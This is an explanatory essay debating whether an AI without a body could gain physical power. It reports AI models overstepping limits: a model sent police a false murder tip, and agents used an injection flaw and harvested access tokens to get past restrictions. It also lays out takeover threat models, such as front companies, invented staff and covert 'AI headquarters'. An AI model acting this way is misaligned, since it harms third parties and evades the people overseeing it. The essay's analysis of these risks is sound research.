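# Can an AI Without a Body Gain Power Over the Physical World Through Many Weak Channels?

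## What it means for an AI without a body to influence the physical world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system without a body can affect the physical world only indirectly, for example through a person who acts on its messages, a machine on a network, or a laboratory that takes orders online. People who study AI risk disagree about how much power such a system could gain this way. Some argue that there are so many of these channels that one or a few would be enough, even if each looks weak when described in detail. Others reply that most of them face the same obstacles.

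In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips on open homicide cases, and the model filled in the form. It wrote that it might have information and that the police should get in touch if this was relevant. It also claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a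 False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation.

A model's text could therefore affect a detective's work through a form that the police had built for the public, which accepted text from a program as readily as from a witness. This channel was weak, at least for a vague and anonymous message. It is hard to tell from this case how much influence a better message would have, because the model was probably not trying to achieve anything. Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content for its task. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they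 did not rule out forms.

The submission was marked as spam and had no effect, but how long it went unnoticed is less reassuring. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

### Channels and routes

A non-embodied AI is an AI system that has no robot body of its own and acts only by sending and receiving data. An AI that steers a rented robot over the internet still counts as non-embodied, because the robot does not belong to the system and is one of the things it acts through. The AI also runs on physical computers, which people currently have to power and repair.

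A channel is a way for an AI's output on a computer to lead to a physical change. For example, an AI can send a courier money and an address, and the courier moves a parcel across town. The police tip form is also a channel, but an unreliable one, because nothing physical happens unless a person reads the tip and decides to act on it.

A route is a complete sequence of steps, through one or more channels, from the AI's starting position to a stated physical goal. If the goal is a working machine shop, the AI needs money in an account that it can use and that nobody freezes. It needs a landlord who will grant a lease and a person or company to sign as tenant. Someone has to order the machines, take delivery, install them and connect the power. Someone also has to inspect the result and report honestly whether it works, because the AI sees only the photographs and messages that people send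 it. After that, the rent has to be paid regularly. Each step uses an ordinary channel, such as a courier delivering equipment, but evidence that an AI can pay a courier is only a small part of the evidence that it can get a workshop built.

Sotala's blog post on his own research, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes several ways an AI could come to act freely. It might escape from its developers by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. Its developers might release it on purpose, for instance because a competitor is making money from releasing its own AI. Or it might stay formally confined as an adviser to a corporation, but have such a good record that no manager wants to risk their job by going against its advice.

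The AI's starting position makes a large difference in the machine shop example. An AI that already runs purchasing for a manufacturer has an account, a trading name, a delivery address and staff who expect instructions from it. An escaped AI running on stolen computing time has none of these and has a reason to hide. The same route could be ordinary business for the first AI and close to impossible for the second.

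### Four levels of influence

"Influence over the physical world" covers everything from a delivered parcel to rule over the planet. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. **A single effect.** One physical thing happens that would not have happened otherwise. A parcel arrives, or a detective drives out to a street. The Philadelphia tip would have reached this level if someone had acted on it.
2. **Sustained work and resources.** People or machines keep doing things for the AI over weeks or months, and the AI can keep paying for it or otherwise keep it going. The machine shop belongs here.
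3. **Catastrophic damage.** The AI causes harm on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic.
4. **Lasting control.** The AI determines what happens in the world at large, and people cannot take that power back.

Two terms in the literature describe the capabilities behind the upper two levels. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a set of technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Kaj Sotala added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. Both terms describe what an AI would be able to do, so an AI could hold a major strategic advantage for years without harming anybody.

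Sotala wanted the second term because he thought a hostile AI might well act before it was sure of winning. Much of the earlier discussion assumed that it would wait, in which case only the decisive threshold matters. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, each has a reason to act early, even at poor odds, because the other becomes more likely to move first the longer it waits. An AI might also have no interest in ruling anything and want only enough room to protect itself from a stronger rival. Either case could end in enormous loss of life with no AI in charge afterwards. Sotala adds that a disaster of that size could disrupt institutions and long-term planning, which would make a later and worse failure more likely.

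The levels are ordered by how much is at stake, which is not quite the order of difficulty. Catastrophic damage does not require sustained work and resources. Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence. That person needs the right position for only one day, whereas lasting control has to be maintained. The difficulty can also rise or fall without any change in the AI. In Sotala's example, how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences against it are.

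A route can be realistic for one level of influence and hopeless for the next, which bears on the frequent claim in this dispute that "no realistic route" exists. For example, an AI could hire strangers online to run errands. This is an entirely realistic way to produce a single effect, since people accept errands from strangers every day. Whether the AI could sustain work this way depends on money and on how long it can avoid awkward questions. Hiring strangers is hopeless on its own as a way to gain lasting control, because no number of errands adds up to authority over an army or a government.

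An attack on the electricity grid might plausibly cause catastrophic damage and still be a terrible way for an AI to gain control, since the AI's own computers need the same grid.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether a route is realistic and both be right, if one is thinking of an AI that pays somebody to collect a package and the other of an AI that governs. Claims such as "no route is realistic" and "there are obviously plenty of routes" have no definite meaning until the speaker names the level of influence.

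### What AI agents do through a computer in late 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's October report gives a fair picture of what agents can do with those tools because it covers what they did when the intended way was blocked. Bot Mutiny describes several of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis and could not reach it. It found a script on the server that returned any file a visitor requested, and used the script to fetch the script's own code. That code had an injection flaw, a bug that lets a visitor's input run as a command, and the model used the flaw to run commands on the server. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, opened the configuration of a local government's online property map, found valid access tokens in it, and used them to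 query the map's server directly. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

Most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish the task as given. The company has stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had seen something similar in a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 had live internet access and took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on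 its generally released models, so the figure is better evidence of what the model can do than of what an ordinary customer would see.

In the October cases, the agents got past obstacles inside computers with some ingenuity, but the results stayed inside computers, where commands ran and databases returned records. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic was assessing its own product, but nothing in the cases it described contradicts that judgment. The police tip was the only action aimed directly at people in the physical world, and it was also the clumsiest.

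Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much more from later systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has no body, but it has every interface available to a person working remotely, so it can give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. It can also operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, though the response time of the physical world might limit them. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

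He also responds to what he considers the best available argument that such a country could not take over the world, which is that it has no body. First, the AI could seize existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. Second, control may not require physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

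Both parts of Amodei's argument seem right, but his conclusion goes further than they do. Channels such as self-driving cars and obedient strangers make it easy to believe that an AI could cause single physical effects, and fairly easy to believe that it could sustain physical work. Amodei concludes that his imagined country has "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", which would mean lasting control. To support that, he needs either a route from these channels to lasting control or a reason to think one exists although nobody has described it. In this passage he relies mostly on such a reason, which is how capable the AI is by definition. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is a fair way to argue.

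### What the question leaves aside

What an AI could do is a separate question from what it would try to do. Amodei makes the same distinction and calls the "if it chose to" part the key question. He rejects the confident claim that trained models will simply do as people ask, because developers have already seen them deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejects the equally confident claim that training must produce a drive for power, which he thinks rests on a loose story about incentives rather than a proof. The question of physical reach is open whichever claim is correct. It would remain open if the AI had no ambitions and a dictator or a terrorist group were giving it orders, and the Philadelphia tip required no ambition from anyone.

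Motive does affect which level of influence an AI would seek. Sotala notes that how capable an AI has to be before it turns on its developers depends on its goals and on the resources it and its rivals have. An AI that wanted only to keep running out of its developers' reach would need sustained work and resources, but it might never need to reach the levels above.

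## The case that many routes are enough

People who expect an AI without a body to gain great physical power usually argue that there are many routes and that it hardly matters which one works. They tend to mix four arguments that need different evidence: an AI on the internet can do whatever a remote worker can; it could exist in enormous numbers; it could combine weak channels into something stronger; and any route that people can describe shows only the minimum that a more capable system could do.

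### The 2014 request for takeover mechanisms

Versions of all four appeared in the replies to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, in which Katja Grace (2014) asked readers of the forum LessWrong how an AI could get from being an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" to commanding physical resources. Grace was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She quoted a "classic story" by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI learns to design proteins, orders biological material by email from commercial laboratories, gets somebody to mix what arrives, and uses the product to build increasingly capable machinery.

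Grace asked what else an AI might do if it could not do that. She wanted ways for an AI to get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. She also welcomed partial ideas.

Grace and Muehlhauser wrote *Project guide* for researchers who might turn the suggestions into a paper, and it gives two purposes for the list. They hoped that knowing the routes would help people guard them, for instance through surveillance or better security. They also expected people to take AI risk more seriously if they could picture how it might happen. These purposes can conflict, because the most vivid route may not be the one most worth guarding. A commenter called Lumifer complained that Grace was really asking for scary stories, and said a proper analysis would begin with a couple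 of pages on the available technology, what the AI needs to run, and what it wants.

Another commenter, private_messaging, proposed "vintage stories" instead. It is 1920, and an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI ends up doing the calculations for all the big companies and takes over the world. The flaw in this story is that the technology needed to build such an AI would have given everybody fast calculation anyway, so the AI would have had nothing special to sell. private_messaging thought the protein story had the same flaw.

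Later progress on protein folding partly supported each side. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He is right that this step came much sooner than the critics expected. But AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool that biologists everywhere can use, and it arrived well before any AI that could take over the world, which is roughly what one would expect from the 1920 story. Predicting a protein's shape is also far short of designing a working machine out of proteins.

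The 1920 objection is most convincing against a route that depends on one remarkable skill, and less convincing against one in which the AI has no unique product but does a great many ordinary jobs.

In the thread of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one commenter asked whether the US National Security Agency could carry out any of the proposed schemes. The agency already had thousands of skilled people, huge computing resources, knowledge of weaknesses in other people's systems, and the law on its side. The commenter asked why an AI would succeed if the agency could not take over the world without crippling itself. One reply was that the agency cannot multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its employees would go only so far from its official mission. Another was that of course the agency could do it.

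The questioner answered that a bioweapon would wreck the industrial civilisation the agency depends on, while blackmail would work only until other countries organised a credible threat in return. XiXiDu, a frequent critic in the thread, made a similar point about Stuxnet, malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges but did not let its makers use Iran's nuclear programme. In much of the thread, commenters did not distinguish catastrophic damage from lasting control, and those who had one in mind often answered people who had the other.

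MIRI staff disagreed about whether the exercise was worth doing. One, Louie, called it a waste of time that gives people a false sense of understanding, because it makes them focus on vivid scenarios that are unlikely to happen. The colleague who had asked Grace to write the post replied that he, at least, wanted the list.

### Whatever a remote worker can do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answered the question about bodies again in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI with direct internet access can do "anything a remote human worker or hacker could do" and can get people's help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or just by asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

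Yudkowsky and Soares also give some early examples of AIs influencing people. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could do if it set out to win supporters. They add that AI companies might choose to put their systems in charge of robots, and that a superintelligence might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They say that people who think of an AI as stuck in a box are suffering from a "failure of imagination".

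This seems to be a correct reply to the objection that an AI has no body. A purchasing manager who works from home can move tonnes of steel in a week by email, and the supplier has no reason to care whether the emails come from a person or an AI. The GPT-4o case is some evidence that people will act on behalf of a model, though demanding a product back takes much less effort than doing physical work for a model.

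But a remote worker also has a legal name, a bank account and a work history, and can turn up in person if the bank insists. An escaped AI would have to borrow or fake the name, the account and the work history. One of the 2014 commenters thought a crucial limit would be finding financial services that never require a physical signature. The jailed crime boss has associates who learned to obey before the arrest, so the example is good evidence that someone can keep running an organisation without being present, but weaker evidence that a stranger could build one that way.

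Remote workers and hackers have run companies, stolen fortunes and broken machines, so somebody at a computer can clearly reach the first two levels of influence. But no remote worker has ever taken control of the world, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI could. To do that, an AI would have to be much better than remote workers, or there would have to be a great many copies of it.

The same commenter asked how far human abilities alone would take an AI. It could have any skill that any human has ever had, never tire or make mistakes, and do any number of things at once, as long as a human could plausibly do each one. Under these rules, earning money online and renting computing power looked easy. Recruiting a large and devoted secret organisation was harder to assess. Many people know how to do each part, but the whole plan seemed to the commenter like another version of the nanotechnology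 story.

### Several hundred million copies

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without assuming superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can do from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed for such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ of them per second. The amount of computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run several hundred million copies for a year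 each.

That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which might bring the population into the billions.

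The number is the ratio of training cost to running cost, so it is large only if training costs far more than running. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At her estimate, the same training budget would pay for only about 30 million copies for a year. But he notes that using all of her central assumptions would raise the total, because training would also cost more. He also assumes that the system arrives around 2036, on the early side of her range.

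More recent estimates suggest that this order of magnitude is plausible, but they vary greatly with the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) put the figure for one company at about 7 million, counting only the tasks that AI could then do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as earlier writers had done, gave only about 100,000. In October 2026 Epoch AI started from memory chips instead, and estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. This is close to Karnofsky's number, and nearly a decade early. However, it covers the whole world's supply, which belongs to many owners who mostly want it for other work, and the agents cannot yet do everything a remote worker can.

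Karnofsky also makes two assumptions unrelated to computing, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate with each other. He stipulates both to explore what would happen if they were true. This is how he answers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would balance each other. If the AIs are all on one side, then in his view the total on each side is what matters.

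Several hundred million remote workers could do far more research, earn far more money and try far more routes than one could, though they would still have no hands. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large number of disembodied AIs for the same reason.

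The comparison makes the AIs' lack of bodies look less reassuring. But we could not switch off the people on the other planet, whereas the AIs would run on computers that humans own and power. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but thinks they could overcome it by acquiring their own property, which they would have to do by combining channels.

### Combining channels

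If people could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, they could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. So in Karnofsky's account the AIs first need an "AI headquarters", a place where they can safely run servers and factories. They might recruit human allies who buy or rent it in their own names. They might trick the company that runs them into thinking its servers are doing its own work. If armed forces already rely heavily on AI, the AIs might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky expects them to "mix-and-match" these methods. He calls the account speculative and offers it as examples, since his main worry is the size of the AI population.

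The argument for combining channels is that each can supply what another lacks. An AI with money cannot sign a lease itself, but it can pay a person to sign one. That person can take possession of a building to house computers, and the computers can run more copies of the AI, which can earn more money. Each step is modest on its own, but the new money can pay for another round, so the AI's resources can grow.

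Combining channels also gives an AI substitutes. In the machine shop example, the AI needs both money and a tenant. If it has three ways to get money and three ways to find a tenant, it has nine versions of the route and can switch when one fails. This is the best reason to think that weak channels can achieve more together than separately. Substitutes help only if they fail for different reasons. If banks learn to freeze every account the AI can use, all nine versions fail at once.

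Combining routes also takes time and adds steps, each of which can go wrong. One critic in the 2014 thread argued that a longer plan is more likely to be discovered. Another commenter answered that this depends on how visible the plan is at any one time. For example, a hasty plan that takes six months and runs a 5% risk of discovery each month would have a total risk of about 26%. A quiet plan that takes ten years with a monthly risk of 0.2% would have a total risk of about 21%. A slower plan can therefore be safer for the AI if it can keep the monthly risk that low, but it is doubtful that it could do so while buying buildings and hiring people.

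One commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* proposed, as a conservative standard, that taking over the world means capturing 25% of world output. World output was then about $85 trillion a year. The same commenter guessed that an AI controlling all high-frequency trading would make a billion or two a year. Getting from $1 billion a year to a quarter of world output takes about fourteen doublings. A believer in the loop can reply that fourteen doublings need not take long for a population that thinks fast and reinvests everything. But the later doublings would involve amounts the size of national economies. The AI probably couldn't stay hidden by then, so it would need people to tolerate it or be unable to stop it.

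### Described routes as a minimum

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the mail-order story a "lower-bound model". He uses it to show that at least one route exists, not to predict what would happen. His general claim is that a mind with sufficiently high cognitive powers could start from any channel of moderate bandwidth and build up to overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise presents its scenarios as proofs of concept and "rough lower bounds" on what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might do. It calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture", partly because such a system would deliberately favour strategies people had not foreseen.

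The argument is sound within limits. If a person can describe a route that would work, a system that plans better than that person can use the same route or find a better one, so its chance of success is at least as high as that of the best route anyone has described.

The minimum this argument sets for the AI's chances is the chance that the best described route would work. If that route would work half the time, the AI's chances are at least even. If it would work one time in a thousand, the minimum is only one in a thousand, and if it includes an impossible step, the minimum is zero. Critics who say that every described route is unrealistic are therefore raising a relevant objection. Supporters often answer that the AI would think of something better. It might, but this answer doesn't set a minimum, because it relies on routes that nobody can specify and that need their own justification.

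MIRI also uses examples from nature to set a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. Algae can be thought of as solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and trees make building material largely out of air. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could "at least" match such feats, so it would not need to exceed the biological world to displace humans.

The existence of algae proves that physics permits such machines, but not that a designer who starts with a computer and other people's laboratories could build something comparable in a useful amount of time. Evolution had billions of years of physical trials. How many experiments a much better designer would need is an open question, and a very important one, because each experiment takes place in the physical world.

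Some people go further and make success part of the definition of superintelligence. One of the 2014 commenters declined to give any scenario because a real superintelligence could use whatever was available, and an AI that specifically needed nanomachines, money or weapons would not be one. Another commenter in the thread complained that people on LessWrong used superintelligence as "a fully general counterargument", and that some limits hold for any amount of intelligence. The complaint seems fair, because defining a superintelligence as a system that can take over with whatever is available leaves open whether anyone will build one.

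### Why list many paths

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes several pathways by which an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Each could be sufficient by itself, so blocking one would not make people safe. This kind of argument is called disjunctive because it holds that an outcome is likely when any one of several things would bring it about. Sotala set out to counter a criticism often made of AI risk, that it depends on several things all happening, in that the AI has to escape, then become powerful, and do so quickly enough that nobody notices.

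Sotala later argued that a single scenario is a poor way to make the case because it leads people to overlook the alternatives and invites the criticism that the story has too many "burdensome details". Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true, since the whole cannot be more probable than any of its parts. Sotala agrees with this criticism. He proposes describing the range of possible scenarios instead of defending one.

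*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) builds scenarios by varying how large an advantage the AI gains, when it turns against people, where its capabilities come from, how it becomes free to act, and how many AIs there are. In one combination, a single AI escapes, improves itself and attacks. In another, companies and governments hand over more and more functions to AIs until people depend on them. In a third, many weak AIs make desperate early attempts to gain power. In these scenarios, an AI might need great ability in only one crucial area, such as manipulating people or attacking computer systems, rather than superhuman ability in everything.

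This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refuting one story refutes them all, but it covers physical channels less than the word "disjunctive" suggests. Three of the four pathways in the 2016 post concern how an AI might suddenly become much more capable: software catches up with hardware that is already plentiful, machines design faster machines, or an AI designs a smarter AI. Only the fourth, the gradual handover of work to machines, describes how AI comes to control things outside a computer. Sotala himself notes that if making new hardware required human labour, this would slow the process of machines designing faster machines.

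Lists of channels have a different weakness. A long compendium on LessWrong, for example, sorts the options of an AI with roughly the skill of human experts into hacking, spreading through internet infrastructure, acquiring capital, social manipulation and information warfare, and more speculative research and development. Its compiler is not worried if readers reject particular entries, because an AI does not need every option to be realistic. That would be a good defence if each entry were a complete route, but most are channels or parts of routes, and the more ambitious ones depend on success with the basic ones. A reader could accept nearly all the entries on money and persuasion and still doubt the compiler's conclusion that any leak of such an AI means complete strategic loss unless people contain it at once.

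Soares (2022) makes the boldest use of the word "disjunctive", in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes at more than 90%, because so many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI safely, researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and the organisations that build it have to recognise a real solution and act on it under pressure. Soares grants that simply multiplying the probabilities of these things would be wrong, because they are correlated and success at one can partly make up for failure at another. He thinks the correlation makes survival likelier than multiplication would suggest, since being able to solve one of the problems is evidence of being able to solve the others. But he also thinks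 they all depend on humanity's general competence, which he rates very low.

Soares is describing ways people could fail to build an AI with acceptable goals, not physical channels, and he assumes that such a failure would be fatal. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had put the chance of an early rogue AI defeating humanity near 100% without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He argued that people can do science only as a side effect of evolution, and that a program that taught itself the board game Go for about three days had overtaken 2,500 years of human play. This is a reason to expect AI to be very capable, but it doesn't explain how AI would use that capability to affect the physical world. The Go example doesn't address that question because every move in Go takes effect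 as soon as the player chooses it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic analyses also rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily, "via a wide variety of paths". Without that assumption, he argues, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated choice, because an attempt might fail.

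## The case that the physical world stays out of reach

Sceptics reject the assumption that an AI could take over the world easily and by many routes. Many accept that AI may come to think better than people, but they argue that power over the physical world also takes workers, equipment, time and trust, and that an AI without a body starts with none of these. Nearly every route needs some of them, so the sceptics do not have to refute each route separately.

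### Manpower, infrastructure and resources

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). Lee finds it plausible that AI systems will match or perhaps surpass human thinking and speed up their own improvement. But he disagrees with Bostrom about whether they could then take control of the world. Lee argues that this would take manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start without control of any of them.

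Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. He could not build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars over six years. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Harry Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help to build it, and might well lose control of it to the helpers.

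The example is better evidence about control than about damage. Szilard had no authority and no staff, yet a letter signed by Einstein helped start a vast weapons programme. That much influence might be enough for an AI that only wanted a terrible weapon to exist. But the US government had its own reasons to want the bomb, and no letter would have got Szilard one to use against that government.

Lee also tries to explain why intelligence and power seem to go together. He argues that a modern human sent back 100,000 years would not rule the neighbouring Neanderthals, because even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed before finishing a gun. In his view, intelligence made people powerful mainly by letting them form large societies of specialised workers. He quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says that modern industry needs equipment of every size, from oil refineries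 to scanning electron microscopes, and that each tool relies on a layer of other tools below it.

Unlike the time traveller, who arrives in a world without industry, an AI would arrive in ours and could place orders. In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), a review of takeover scenarios, José Luis Ricón writes that a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London not much more. He argues that it becomes dangerous in a society where nearly anonymous customers can rent computing power and people deal with each other largely through screens. If he is right, an AI's lack of infrastructure matters only if the people who run the infrastructure would refuse to work for it.

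### Dupes and co-conspirators

Lee thinks that too few people would help an AI. People trust old friends more than strangers, and they find a conversation in person more persuasive than a phone call or an email. An AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anybody. It might trick some gullible people into sending money or confidential information, but Lee says it would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and hide what they are doing from the people closest to them. He finds it hard to imagine how an AI could inspire that kind of loyalty in many people.

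A 2022 critique on an effective altruism forum makes a similar argument from history. The critic says that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers largely through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and doubts that an AI could do the same through text or video. The AI could use a front man, but then it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. It could pay people, but governments can freeze its money. It could seize territory to protect its assets from being frozen, but other countries could blockade it. The critic adds that Vladimir Putin has more power than an AI could easily acquire and still struggles to impose his will on his neighbours.

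One commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne through loyal officials, though the officials sometimes rebelled. The commenter also thought that a charismatic AI could rule openly over people like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. The critic had asked how an AI would learn to manage people. The commenter answered that it would learn by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of users, which is roughly how chatbots have since developed.

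Lee's division into dupes and co-conspirators leaves out employees. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and part of their job was not to ask what the work was for. Ricón sketches how an AI might arrange something similar. The AI would register a company through online services, pose as a reclusive engineer living off an inheritance, and hire a chief of staff to appear in person. It would fill the company's chat system with invented employees so that the real ones do not wonder how so few people get so much done.

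Ricón expects that somebody would eventually notice, because staff would talk about their exciting job and how fast they were making robots. Still, an AI that hires people for ordinary jobs needs far fewer co-conspirators, perhaps none for something like the machine shop. Hiring helps less when the project ends in an attack, because the cover story then has to last until it is too late for anyone to act. The Manhattan Project also had a government to vouch for it and to punish people who talked.

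### Experiments take time

The forum critic also doubts that a huge number of fast thinkers would quickly gain a technological lead. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but it is not clear that science or the economy has advanced any faster. The critic thinks research often has to wait for better data, better instruments or some earlier idea, and that a shortage of clever people is not the main limit. This would explain why several researchers so often make the same discovery at about the same time. DeepMind's program AlphaZero could master Go by playing against itself because the rules of Go are completely known. An AI scientist could not "research against itself", because it would have to measure something to learn whether it was right.

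Weapons take longer still. By the critic's account, the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take years. The critic concludes that even an AI with roughly human ability or better would probably need years to design and build a nanofactory (a plant for making molecular machines), and that having to work in secret would make this harder.

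Fifteen years is probably too long to use as a guide. Peacetime procurement is slow partly because of budgets and politics, and the atomic bomb took six years by Lee's count. But the builders of all these things legally controlled factories and test sites, and had thousands of engineers willing to work for them.

The commenter who defended rule from behind the throne also argued that intelligence and experimentation can substitute for each other, so a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, at least for some technologies. One such technology could be enough to give it power over the physical world. The commenter pointed to people who race through video games, who finish much faster than ordinary good players even without exploiting bugs. But they are fast because they have played the same game over and over, and an AI would have no such practice with a machine nobody has built.

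The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic would say three to ten. If that guess was right, the two disagreed less than they seemed to, since their estimates overlapped between three and five years.

Ricón quotes the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who argues that tests are hard to avoid. Nobody can calculate the boiling point of water from first principles, although physicists know the principles precisely, and rocket engineers still need test stands. An AI that wanted to build a killer robot would therefore need a place to test it. Ricón finds this argument reasonable but not conclusive.

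Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the argument into a mathematical model. An agent picks hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction $r$ are productive. Its intelligence, $\beta$, is the probability that it picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next pick is productive is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

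and a smarter agent's advantage in speed is the ratio of its chance to the other agent's. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ then picks a productive one 91% of the time and an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ does so 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which is nine in this case.

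In the model, every test takes the same time no matter who chose it. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose correctly needed 9.4 units of time to make all the available discoveries when each test took one unit. It needed 902 when each test took 100 units, a duration meant to represent physical experiments.

Most of this follows from the assumptions. The limit of nine depends on setting an ordinary agent's $\beta$ to 0.1, and the second simulation is slow because Luuk made the tests slow. The model also has one agent picking one hypothesis at a time, so it doesn't describe Karnofsky's population of AIs, which could run many tests at once if it had enough laboratories. Even so, an AI could be many times faster than human scientists and still take years, because the time an experiment needs doesn't depend on who designed it.

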